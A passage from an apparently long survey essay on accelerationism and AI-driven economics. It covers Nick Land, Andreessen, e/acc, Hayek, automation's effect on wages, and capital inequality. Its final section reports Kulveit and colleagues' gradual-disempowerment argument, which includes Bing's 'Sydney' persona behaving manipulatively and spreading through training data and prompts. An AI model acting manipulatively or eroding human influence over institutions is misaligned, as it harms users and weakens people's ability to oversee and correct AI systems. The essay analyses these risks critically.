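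Davis is persuasive about the rhetoric, since executives who call a technology inevitable don't have to defend their decision to build it. But people can make something without controlling the result, as drivers do when they create a traffic jam that none of them chose. Land can accept that each investment has a human purpose and still argue that competition determines the investments' combined effect. He also argues that acceleration shortens the time available for decisions, so institutions respond to events too late to direct them.

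Ownership is harder for Land to explain away. Wark (2017) points out in *On Nick Land* that Land expects AI to arrive as somebody's property but never pursues the question of who owns it. Owners can sell a system, restrict it or spend what it earns. The thrifty owner's share in the calculation above depends on 50 years without a war, a wealth tax or an heir who overspends.

States matter too, even in Land's own examples. *Meltdown* praises China's special economic zones, where markets were unusually free, but the Chinese government created those zones and could have closed them. Land's later politics raise the same difficulty. In the 2010s he became a leading figure in neoreaction, a movement that wants to replace democracy with authoritarian government, and he also endorses what he calls "race realism". The New World reports his complaint that universities, the media and officials are obstructing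 the path to a "techno-commercial Singularity". If they can obstruct it, politics has some power over the process. Land could reply that obstruction only lets a freer country get ahead, but then rivalry between states would be driving the process alongside capital.

### Acceleration without capitalism

Williams and Nick Srnicek took the opposite political lesson from Deleuze and Guattari. In their 2013 manifesto for left accelerationism, they argued that capitalism now holds technology back by directing it towards narrow and often pointless ends. In his essay, Williams proposes taking over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and using them for collective purposes. He criticises the left's attachment to small local projects, and wants people to use modelling and data to govern a complex economy while accepting that they can't predict it perfectly.

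Williams argues that Land confuses speed with acceleration, because capitalism may move fast but always in the same direction, towards more accumulation. He also complained that it had delivered only slightly better gadgets. That complaint has become much less convincing since the rise of generative AI, but his point about direction doesn't depend on it.

Land answers that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial, because anything that consistently speeds up society is capital by definition. This makes his claim that only capital accelerates society true by definition, so we learn nothing about markets from it. If a socialist government doubled the rate of invention, Land would have to call its planning ministry capital.

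The space race is a better test. The American and Soviet governments advanced rocketry very quickly without needing to make a profit, which supports Williams's argument. But as he notes, both programmes shrank from the 1970s under political pressure and budget cuts. Without profits to fund further development, a public programme depends on renewed political support. Left accelerationists would therefore have to build institutions that kept investing for decades, and Williams explains the need for these more fully than how they would work.

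### When the loop damages its surroundings

Tuomas accepts that Land identified real tendencies, above all automation, but argues that the climate crisis threatens the future Land celebrates. Markets often handle a scarce material well, because its price rises and firms look for substitutes. But unless a government charges for greenhouse gas emissions, the damage they cause doesn't appear in the polluter's accounts, so selection for profit doesn't penalize it. A firm that cut its emissions at its own expense could even lose out to one that didn't.

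Warming might not stop a highly automated economy, since machines tolerate heat and drought better than crops do. But today's machines still depend on people who need those crops, and on ports, power lines and political order. Capitalism could damage these before it could run without them. In the terms of "Circuitries", it would then be a short-range runaway process that Land had mistaken for a long-range one.

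Land also undervalues stabilising feedback. A governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, which makes the engine more useful because it doesn't tear itself apart. Central banks and courts do something similar for markets. If growth over centuries depends on such restraints, removing them could end the acceleration instead of completing it.

### A following in Silicon Valley

Land had little influence outside art and theory for years after he left Warwick. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), an article in The New Yorker, describes his return to San Francisco for his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. The founder of an AI-run hedge fund paid for the trip, and the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney hosted a party for about a hundred people. Many of those who stayed to question Land said they worked for AI companies, including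 OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked him what the point of politics was and whether to have children.

The evening shows that some people who build AI take Land's ideas seriously, but it doesn't show that the ideas affect what they build. Land himself plays down his influence. The New World quotes him as saying that the "direction of travel" runs the other way, and that technology is now catching up with what he wrote. It is also unclear why the process he describes would need his admirers' support if it needs nobody's consent. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, argues that both technologists and terrorists wrongly treat accelerationism as a weapon for changing the world, when Land had something darker in mind.

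At the party, the musician Grimes asked whether people could direct self-improving AI towards human ends. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that its own ends were more beautiful. Land's best-known admirer, the investor Marc Andreessen, has called him his "favorite philosopher" but expects the same union of technology and capital to make people richer.

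## What do free-market optimists expect the transition to deliver?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) predicted that free markets and technology would together make almost every material good cheap. Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to the general public, and later co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wrote the manifesto mostly in one-line paragraphs, and the reporter Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 113 uses of "We believe". The lines about markets form an argument, but he leaves readers to connect them.

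### From prices to plenty

Entrepreneurs can tell from a high price that buyers want more of something than sellers supply. They enter the market, and their competition brings the price down. Buyers then have money left over, which Andreessen counts as equivalent to a rise in income. He thinks human wants are endless, so he expects people to spend that money on new products, which take more workers and machines to make. The best ideas combine into better ones, and the cycle starts again at a higher level of output.

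Intelligence and energy matter most in this cycle because almost everything takes intelligence to design and energy to make. Andreessen expects that if AI made intelligence cheap and nuclear reactors made energy cheap, physical goods would eventually cost no more than pencils. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

How much people gain depends on which prices fall. If half of a family's spending goes on things that become free, and the rest, such as housing and nursing, costs the same as before, the family can buy twice as much of the rest. That is a large but finite gain. If the supply of land is fixed, families with more to spend will also bid up the price of housing and lose part of what they gained. Jones and Tonetti's weak links limit abundance in the same way. Andreessen's case for abundance therefore depends on cheap intelligence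 and energy lowering nearly every price.

The energy target also faces a physical limit. Andreessen would raise everyone to the American level of consumption and then multiply that by a thousand. Americans use energy at an average rate of about 9 kilowatts each, so a thousand times as much for 8.2 billion people would equal roughly 60 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even when it comes from nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon dioxide. This much heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. However, Andreessen expects people to settle other planets, where some of the growth could take place.

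Andreessen also expects abundance to support 50 billion people or more, who would have more ideas and create more abundance. That would restart Kremer's loop. He acknowledges that developed countries are losing population, but he doesn't explain why even more wealth would make families larger again.

This argument doesn't show that each round of the cycle would be quicker than the last. Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to support that claim, but he also calls for a deliberate effort "to ensure the fulfillment" of the law, which suggests it may not hold on its own. Without some other reason for acceleration, his upward spiral could be ordinary exponential growth.

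### Hayek's knowledge problem

Andreessen's case against planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) started from the fact that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. These facts change daily, and official statistics leave them out by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. A planner who relied on those statistics would decide too late and without the details that mattered. Hayek concluded that the people with this local knowledge must make the decisions.

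But people on the spot can't see the rest of the economy, and they learn what they need to know about it from prices. If a source of tin dries up or someone finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive. A canning company that knows nothing about the cause will use less tin or switch to another material. That material then becomes more expensive, and its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although only a handful know the cause. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that passes on only the most essential information.

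Andreessen turns Hayek's argument into the claim that the centre "knows nothing" and that planning is doomed. Hayek was more careful. He accepted that market adjustments are never perfect and asked which system makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have. His argument explains how an economy copes with change but gives no reason to expect runaway growth.

### A machine that serves people

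Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, but his hopes for material wealth are as high as any utopian's. He titles one section "Not Utopia, But Close Enough" and rejects a planned and perfect society. He sides instead with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which takes people as they are and expects improvement only at the margin. However, Sowell also held that there are no solutions, only trade-offs, whereas Andreessen believes that more technology can solve every material problem.

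Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but draws the opposite conclusion: "It serves us." The reason implicit in his account of markets is that sellers earn money only by offering buyers something they want. This protects people as long as they are the buyers. If owners reinvested nearly everything, companies would mostly sell machines to each other, and pleasing human customers would matter less and less. Land expects competition to push the economy in that direction, and Andreessen offers no argument that it won't.

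### The Extropians

Hayek's ideas had shaped an earlier movement, the Extropians, who wanted science to end ageing and take people beyond their biological limits. Their leading thinker, the philosopher Max More, used "spontaneous order" in *Order Without Orderers* (1991) to mean an order that nobody designed, such as a language or a market. Because a market has no purpose of its own, people can pursue very different purposes within it.

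More applied this to changing the human body and mind. He wanted to abolish the US Food and Drug Administration and let people experiment on themselves with drugs, genetic changes and brain enhancements, as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. He expected some experiments to fail, but he also expected many people trying different things to make discoveries that a central authority would miss. Eventually, people would live a variety of posthuman lives that they had chosen.

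More's position softened over the decade. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), he praised the free market while admitting that it "does not yet exist in a pure form", and noted that some Extropians expected a Singularity. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), he replaced the principle of spontaneous order with "open society" and wrote that Extropians did not regard any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He proposed an "extropia", a framework that people could keep revising, rather than a fixed utopia.

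### Effective accelerationism

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, "Beff Jezos" introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a May 2022 tweet. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded the computer hardware company Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases the movement on one claim about physics and another about economics.

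The physical claim draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. When an outside energy source drives a collection of matter, the matter can rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive results. They want to follow this "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity".

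The optimists' economic claim is that competition among many different firms and ideas finds useful things better than control from above. They support it with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. For example, if half of an industry uses a method that makes firms grow by 10 per cent a year and the other half uses one that brings no growth, the industry grows by 5 per cent in the first year. The better method then has a larger share, so growth rises to about 5.2 per cent in the second year. If every firm had started with a method that brought 5 per cent growth, the industry's growth would have stayed at 5 per cent.

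The physical claim doesn't support the economic one. Even if physics favoured civilisations that use a lot of energy, it wouldn't favour markets over central planning. A planned economy also captures energy and turns it into heat, and a wasteful one may use more energy to produce the same goods. A forest fire releases energy very quickly without building anything. Thermodynamics also determines which changes can happen but not how fast, and England's equations allow other factors to outweigh dissipation, such as how easily matter can reach a given arrangement.

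A physical tendency also wouldn't be good just because it exists. In reply to the post, one reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

Part of the economic claim holds up on its own, because trying many methods and copying the best ones is a good way to learn. But this is an argument for experiments in general, and a government could also run several pilot schemes and expand the most successful. Markets have the advantage that a failing firm runs out of money, while a failing agency may keep its budget.

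The movement's followers also disagree about who the transition is for. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, holds a view close to Andreessen's. In a tweet quoted in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), he said that e/acc cares about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Beff Jezos and bayeslord are closer to Land. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and think intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars.

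### Promises from company leaders

Heads of technology companies make similar forecasts but usually give markets a smaller role. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and, like Andreessen, expected intelligence and energy to become abundant. The policy writer James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, describes several feedback loops in Altman's forecast: AI improves research, which leads to better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

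Altman expects each advance to seem routine soon after it arrives. This makes his forecast hard to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that any new capability could then count as a sign that the singularity has begun.

Altman was vague about how the wealth would reach people. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and thought that a much richer world could consider policies it couldn't afford before. He wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Falling prices alone would not achieve all of these aims. He had been more specific in a 2021 essay, which proposed taxing large companies and land to pay every adult a yearly share. Andreessen, by contrast, thinks a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

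Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarises Altman's thesis as "AI is all upside", which overlooks the job losses he predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

Elon Musk makes larger predictions with less explanation. In 2023 he predicted a "universal high income", and in 2025 he said that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop mattering. He expects AI and robots to make goods plentiful enough for this, but has said much less about who would own the robots. If money and prices stopped mattering, people would need another way to allocate things that remained scarce, such as houses by the sea.

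The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis argues that once a product becomes digital, the cost of another copy falls almost to zero and nearly everyone can have it. A cheap phone now includes a camera, a map and an encyclopaedia that would once have cost thousands of dollars. The argument applies much better to information than to houses or hospital care. Diamandis also has a financial interest in the forecast. *The Point of No Return* reports that members pay premium fees to join his Abundance360 community, which he advertises as "a 25-year journey to the Singularity".

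### Will sellers have rivals?

Competition lowers prices only while it lasts. Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", and in an essay earlier in 2023 he warned that large AI companies might persuade governments to protect them from start-ups and open-source developers. The leading American AI companies have stayed close together so far, but accelerating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one even without government protection.

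In August 1996, during an argument about government on the Extropians' mailing list, More conceded that spontaneous processes "can produce results that themselves are inimical to spontaneous order". He was thinking of governments, but a company that wins an open competition and then buys its remaining rivals would be another example.

Andreessen argues that buyers receive most of the gains from innovation, citing William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Nordhaus studied American business between 1948 and 2001 and estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gains, and that this share then shrank by about a fifth a year, for instance as rivals copied them. Companies in that period generally sold their inventions. AI companies may instead keep their best research systems to themselves, as most of Field and colleagues'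 interviewees expected. The public could still benefit from what those systems invented, but rivals would find it harder to catch up and force prices down, so even with competition, buyers might not receive most of the gains.

Pethokoukis defends the broader argument in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He points out that economists of very different politics agree that technology drives productivity and that productivity drives living standards in the long run. He also gives government a large role in funding basic research. He is right that the link between technology and living standards is standard economics, but it concerns average income over decades and doesn't show that a particular invention will reach a particular group of people.

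People also need an income to buy even very cheap goods. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable however good machines become. If it failed to do so, most people might have little to spend.

### Whose wants do prices carry?

A price reflects how much people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how badly they want something. If a rich man will pay $10,000 for a cosmetic treatment and a poor mother can pay only $100 for her child's medicine, a laboratory that can make only one of them will earn more from the cosmetic. Both prices are accurate and Hayek's network is working properly, but the rich man's mild wish still produces a much stronger signal than the mother's desperate need.

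Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* argues against Andreessen with real examples. Farmers produce enough calories for everyone, but 2.37 billion people lack adequate food, and 77 per cent of farmland is used to raise livestock. During the Covid pandemic, rich countries hoarded vaccines and refused to waive patents. The food example is a better test of free markets than the vaccine example, which is a poor one because governments did much of the buying and patents are granted by governments.

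Cheaper production can solve part of this problem. Once the medicine costs less than $100 to make, a company can profit by selling it to the mother, and she doesn't need charity. This supports Andreessen's emphasis on falling prices. The share of people in extreme poverty worldwide has also fallen from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth, helped by market reforms in China and India. But growth has done much less for the very poorest. Current Affairs calculates that between 2009 and 2019, average income rose by about $5 a year for the poorest tenth of the world's people and $1,800 for the richest tenth. People with almost no money can't buy even a cheap medicine, so someone has to give them the medicine or the money. Andreessen accepts this in principle, since he wants markets to pay for a welfare system that protects the vulnerable.

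### Can a market correct its mistakes?

The optimists also need markets to stop people from harming others. To do this, More proposed extending property rights so that polluters would have to pay for the damage they cause, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that he wanted to privatise the air. Owners would then have a reason to protect it. But air moves, and a factory might have to negotiate with millions of owners, so in practice the owners would need a body to act for all of them, much like a government.

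Andreessen relies on better technology instead. He notes that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than a century ago. But the population has roughly tripled since then, and the climate responds to total emissions, which are far higher. He is right that nuclear power could have prevented much of this increase, and he blames excessive caution for the shortage of reactors. That is a fair example of regulation causing harm, but it doesn't show that companies would have cut emissions without any rule or tax.

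Damages can compensate for a disaster only if someone survives to collect them, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Even strict liability therefore gives a company too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times its value. Andreessen argues that if people slow AI development, the deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, deaths that a more careful developer could have prevented should count against haste.

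Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that decentralised choice is safer because a corrupt or mistaken central authority damages everything beneath it. This is convincing when failures stay local, since other people can learn from one firm's bankruptcy, but much less so when one failure could affect everyone. If ten independent developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the combined yearly risk is almost 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single, equally careful developer. However, a single developer might be less careful and could abuse its position.

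Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to avoid both dangers in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He would keep development decentralised but favour technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, because he doubts that profit alone would produce enough of them.

### Could AI plan an economy?

Hayek wrote about planners who used paper statistics, and the socialist economist Oskar Lange argued in 1967 that computers had made Hayek's objection obsolete because they could solve the equations that markets solve by trial and error. More replied in advance to the modern version of this argument, saying that planners would fail "no matter how powerful their data processing capacities", partly because so much knowledge is tacit. A good shopkeeper may be unable to explain how she deals with customers, so she can't report it to a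 ministry.

AI weakens this reply. Neural networks learn from examples and can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, so a system that observed millions of sales could learn much of what shopkeepers know without asking them. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also argue that planners would fail even if they could see everything, because models simple enough for people to understand can't capture something as complex as an economy. That objection doesn't apply to an AI planner, which wouldn't need a model that people could understand.

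Other parts of Hayek's case are harder to overcome. People who expect a planner to use their information may hide it or lie, for example to obtain more materials than they need. Some knowledge doesn't exist until people make a choice, since nobody knows how much they would pay for a product they haven't imagined. The economy would also become harder to predict if firms and households had capable AI of their own, so future computers that might plan today's economy well could still struggle with the economy of their own time.

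Hayek noted that even a single mind with all the facts would have to give each scarce resource a number showing its importance, and adjust those numbers as conditions changed. An AI planner would therefore probably use something like prices. It might copy the market's best results and avoid some of its worst. In a July 1996 message that More answered, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked why the arrangement an economy settles on should be the best of the many it could have reached. A planner could compare several arrangements before choosing one.

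A single planner would need a rule for whose wants count and by how much. Whoever wrote that rule would decide for everyone, and anyone who lost out would have nowhere else to go. Markets unfairly give more weight to people with more money, but someone refused by one seller can usually try another.

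## Who would benefit from an economy that no longer needs human labour?

Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, which implies that people could always find something useful to do but doesn't guarantee that the pay would cover their food and rent. If wages fell too low to live on, people would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them.

### Work without a living wage

Suppose a machine can cook 20 meals or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can cook one meal or write one report. The machine is better at both, but its lead is much smaller in cooking. If the person cooks a meal, she frees three minutes of the machine's time, enough for it to write five reports. If she writes a report, she frees 36 seconds, enough for it to cook a fifth of a meal. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and total output is higher if she cooks than if she stays at home.

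But three minutes of machine time cost only 50 cents, so no employer will pay her more than 50 cents for a meal that takes her an hour. Writing reports would earn her 10 cents an hour. She earns the most by cooking, where she has a comparative advantage, but the cost of the machine still limits her pay.

The limit on her wage rises when machine time is scarce. If companies wanted so much computing that the machine cost $400 an hour, she could earn up to $20. But that price would encourage companies to build more machines, and her wage would fall again as the new machines came into use.

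A wage of 50 cents an hour might buy more than it does today, because automation would make many goods cheaper, though not necessarily housing. If a worker's wage fell from $20 an hour to 50 cents and her rent stayed the same, an hour's work would pay for one-fortieth as much housing. Companies that wanted land for data centres and solar farms could also push her rent up.

### When wages rise and when they fall

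In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives this wage limit for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Firms eventually automate all of it, because a fixed number of workers would otherwise limit growth. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, does not have to expand. People may keep some of this work, because so many of them compete for it that their wages are too low for a machine to be worth using.

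In both cases, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. A patient may prefer a human therapist, but Restrepo argues that a sufficiently powerful AI system could make up for the missing human touch. This preference then raises the limit on the therapist's pay but does not remove it. In the long run, wages stop rising, output grows in step with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

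Labour's maximum share of income would fall to half only once the world's computers matched the computing power of everyone's brains. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, a 2023 figure that is now too low. On these numbers, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold. If it doubled every year, this would take 16 to 23 years. Labour's share could fall sooner if AI could do people's jobs with less computing than a brain uses.

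Wages may rise a lot before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later it lowers them, because too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Investment pushes wages up, since more machines create more demand for the remaining human work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of the scenarios, describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

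A simplified calculation shows how the race works. It assumes that each task always receives the same share of spending and that a machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do. Wages are measured relative to those in an economy without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 3.2 | 10 |
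| 70 per cent | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

With more machines per worker, wages peak higher and later. But once machines can do everything, wages no longer depend on the number of machines. With 100 machines per worker, the economy then produces 101 times as much as it would without machines, and workers receive about 1 per cent of that output.

Korinek and Suh's results depend mainly on how many very difficult tasks remain. If there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, wages and output both keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within five years, growth speeds up sharply but wages collapse as automation nears completion. Wages can also fall without full automation if automation outpaces investment. Slowing automation could then raise wages substantially, but society would give up a growing fraction of its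 potential output.

Restrepo is more reassuring about total wages, which he argues can't fall below their level before AI. Workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive economy their wages must be worth at least as much as that output. But his baseline is an economy in which computers do no work, like the first row of the table, so wages could still fall a long way from a later peak. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that combined income from land and labour still wouldn't fall. That helps workers who own land much more than those who don't.

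Some workers could lose heavily even if total wages rose. Firms automate gradually when computing power is the scarce input, because they must obtain more chips, and workers have time to move to other tasks. But if chips are plentiful and only the right software is missing, one breakthrough can automate a job almost immediately. The wages of workers who were well paid because they were scarce then drop straight to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

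### Could inequality grow without limit?

If nearly all income goes to capital, a person's income depends on how much capital they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. While machines needed workers, each extra machine earned its owner less than the last and made workers more valuable, so wages rose as the rich accumulated capital. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

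Small differences in investors' returns can compound into large differences in wealth. If a large fund earned 12 per cent a year and a small saver earned 10 per cent, and both started with the same sum and reinvested everything, the fund would have about six times as much after a century. Trammell and Patel expect returns to differ because the fastest-growing AI companies are often private, and only large investors can buy into them early. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly ordinary houses that automation wouldn't make more productive.

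Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine underused labour with imported equipment.

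Inequality without limit means that the ratio between the richest and everyone else keeps growing. This can happen without everyone else becoming poor, and Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. People invest only if the return covers depreciation plus, he thinks, another 3 to 5 per cent a year to compensate them for waiting. An AI chip might lose 30 per cent of its value in a year as better ones appear. Investors would then need a return of at least 33 per cent, however much capital already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps when capital's share of income was 70 or 80 per cent.

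The 30 per cent figure applies to advanced chips, and most buildings and power lines last far longer. Chips also lose value quickly because the same money soon buys a better one, so investment gets cheaper as old chips become obsolete. Albrecht's stronger argument is that a shortage of land or another fixed resource could reduce returns. But even if capital received only 80 per cent of income, most people would be far poorer than capital owners if they owned almost no capital themselves.

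Restrepo's model shows that Albrecht is also wrong to claim that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly, since workers in the model still earn the value of the computing they save. Their work remains useful, but their share of income disappears because computing keeps growing. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz attacks the essay more broadly, saying it rests on unstated and often absurd assumptions.

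### Sharing the returns

Widespread share ownership would let people live on dividends instead of wages. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public stock held by households, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. The average person in the top 1 per cent owns about 2,700 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for private companies to sell shares to the public. But people who have already lost their wages can't save to buy shares, so someone would have to give them shares.

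*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes taxing large companies and land to finance an American Equity Fund for adult citizens. Each year, the companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. Altman estimated each adult citizen's share at about $13,500 a year within a decade.

Taxing companies' value instead of their profits would help in one possible future Brookings describes, where AI companies reinvest most of their surplus in data centres and power plants and have little profit to tax. Altman's fund would still receive shares in that case. But recipients who had to sell their shares to pay rent would have no growing stake, and rich savers could buy those shares. The fund would also leave out everyone who lost work outside the United States.

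By 2026 Altman was also calling for drastic tax cuts for workers, according to Fortune (2026). Lower taxes on wages would make people cheaper to employ relative to machines, but would not help people without jobs.

Trammell and Patel propose higher tax rates on larger fortunes, especially inherited ones. They admit that this would slow growth, because an automated economy grows by reinvesting. Owners could also move their new investment abroad. If capital earned 100 per cent a year, a low-tax country could have twice as much capital as a high-tax one within a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments would need a global agreement.

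Albrecht replies that even a global tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means investments must earn 8 per cent. Firms then build fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. This is a good argument while people and machines complement each other. Once machines can do everything, wages no longer depend on how much capital there is, and the tax slows growth without reducing pay.

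Albrecht notes that the economist Basil Halperin has suggested taxing consumption or land instead. A land tax wouldn't discourage production, since the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Patel object that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so taxing them can't prevent extreme inequality. It could still prevent poverty, because if the economy became 20 times as large and that share stayed the same, natural resources would earn as much as the whole economy produces today.

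### Growth with little left for people

Taxes and dividends can support people only if an automated economy still produces things for them. Three well-known scenarios describe how it might stop. In the first, from Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), engineers learn to copy human minds into computers. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $5, making another copy is profitable. More copies then compete for work until the wage falls close to $1. This is Malthus's trap again, but the population can double in hours. According to the summary of the book in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), most of the population would be short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, working too fast for ordinary humans to compete.

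In *Ascended Economy?*, a post partly inspired by Nick Land, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Alexander points out that each decision makes sense for a company seeking profit but removes people who wanted something besides profit. If its suppliers and customers did the same, automated companies could trade mainly with one another, and economic activity might eventually have no connection to human wants. However, human owners who keep control of the companies can demand dividends, and the connection remains as long as they eventually spend them.

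Bostrom describes a rich and technically advanced society in which competition has eliminated consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. He calls it a "Disneyland with no children". The scenario assumes that unconscious systems can do the same work more cheaply than conscious ones, but nobody knows whether they can.

Alexander feared that employers would strip Hanson's copied minds of everything unrelated to work, until they were no more human than a car. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander undervalued lives devoted to work, and pointed out how hard Alexander himself worked. Whether the copies would enjoy their work matters for judging Hanson's scenario, but economic statistics couldn't show this, because output could grow equally fast whether or not they did.

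### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because these systems need people to function. People visibly influence them through elections and consumer choices, but the need for human workers, soldiers and officials may be more important. This need is easy to overlook because it has never disappeared.

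Firms need people both to make their products and to buy them, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American output. As AI takes over jobs, strikes become less effective, and people with less money to spend have less influence over what firms produce. A company that requires humans to make decisions may lose business to one that uses AI to make them faster. This shift can begin before the technology is ready. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop paying for training, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

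Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or benefits but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Food could become unaffordable even though the economy looked very rich.

States have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. They compare an AI-powered state to one that can neglect its citizens because it is funded by oil revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring voters. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws too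 complicated for voters or politicians to understand.

The argument about culture compares ideas to living things that spread from host to host. People can hold very harmful beliefs, but a belief that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. If AI systems also create and pass on ideas, a belief could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, they became part of the text used to train later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

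None of this requires hostile AI. A bank lets AI approve loans because its rivals do, a minister uses AI to write better regulations, and a lonely man prefers an AI companion that never loses patience. Each system may do exactly what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual systems obedient wouldn't solve the problem. The disaster in *AI 2027*, by contrast, depends on a system with goals nobody intended.

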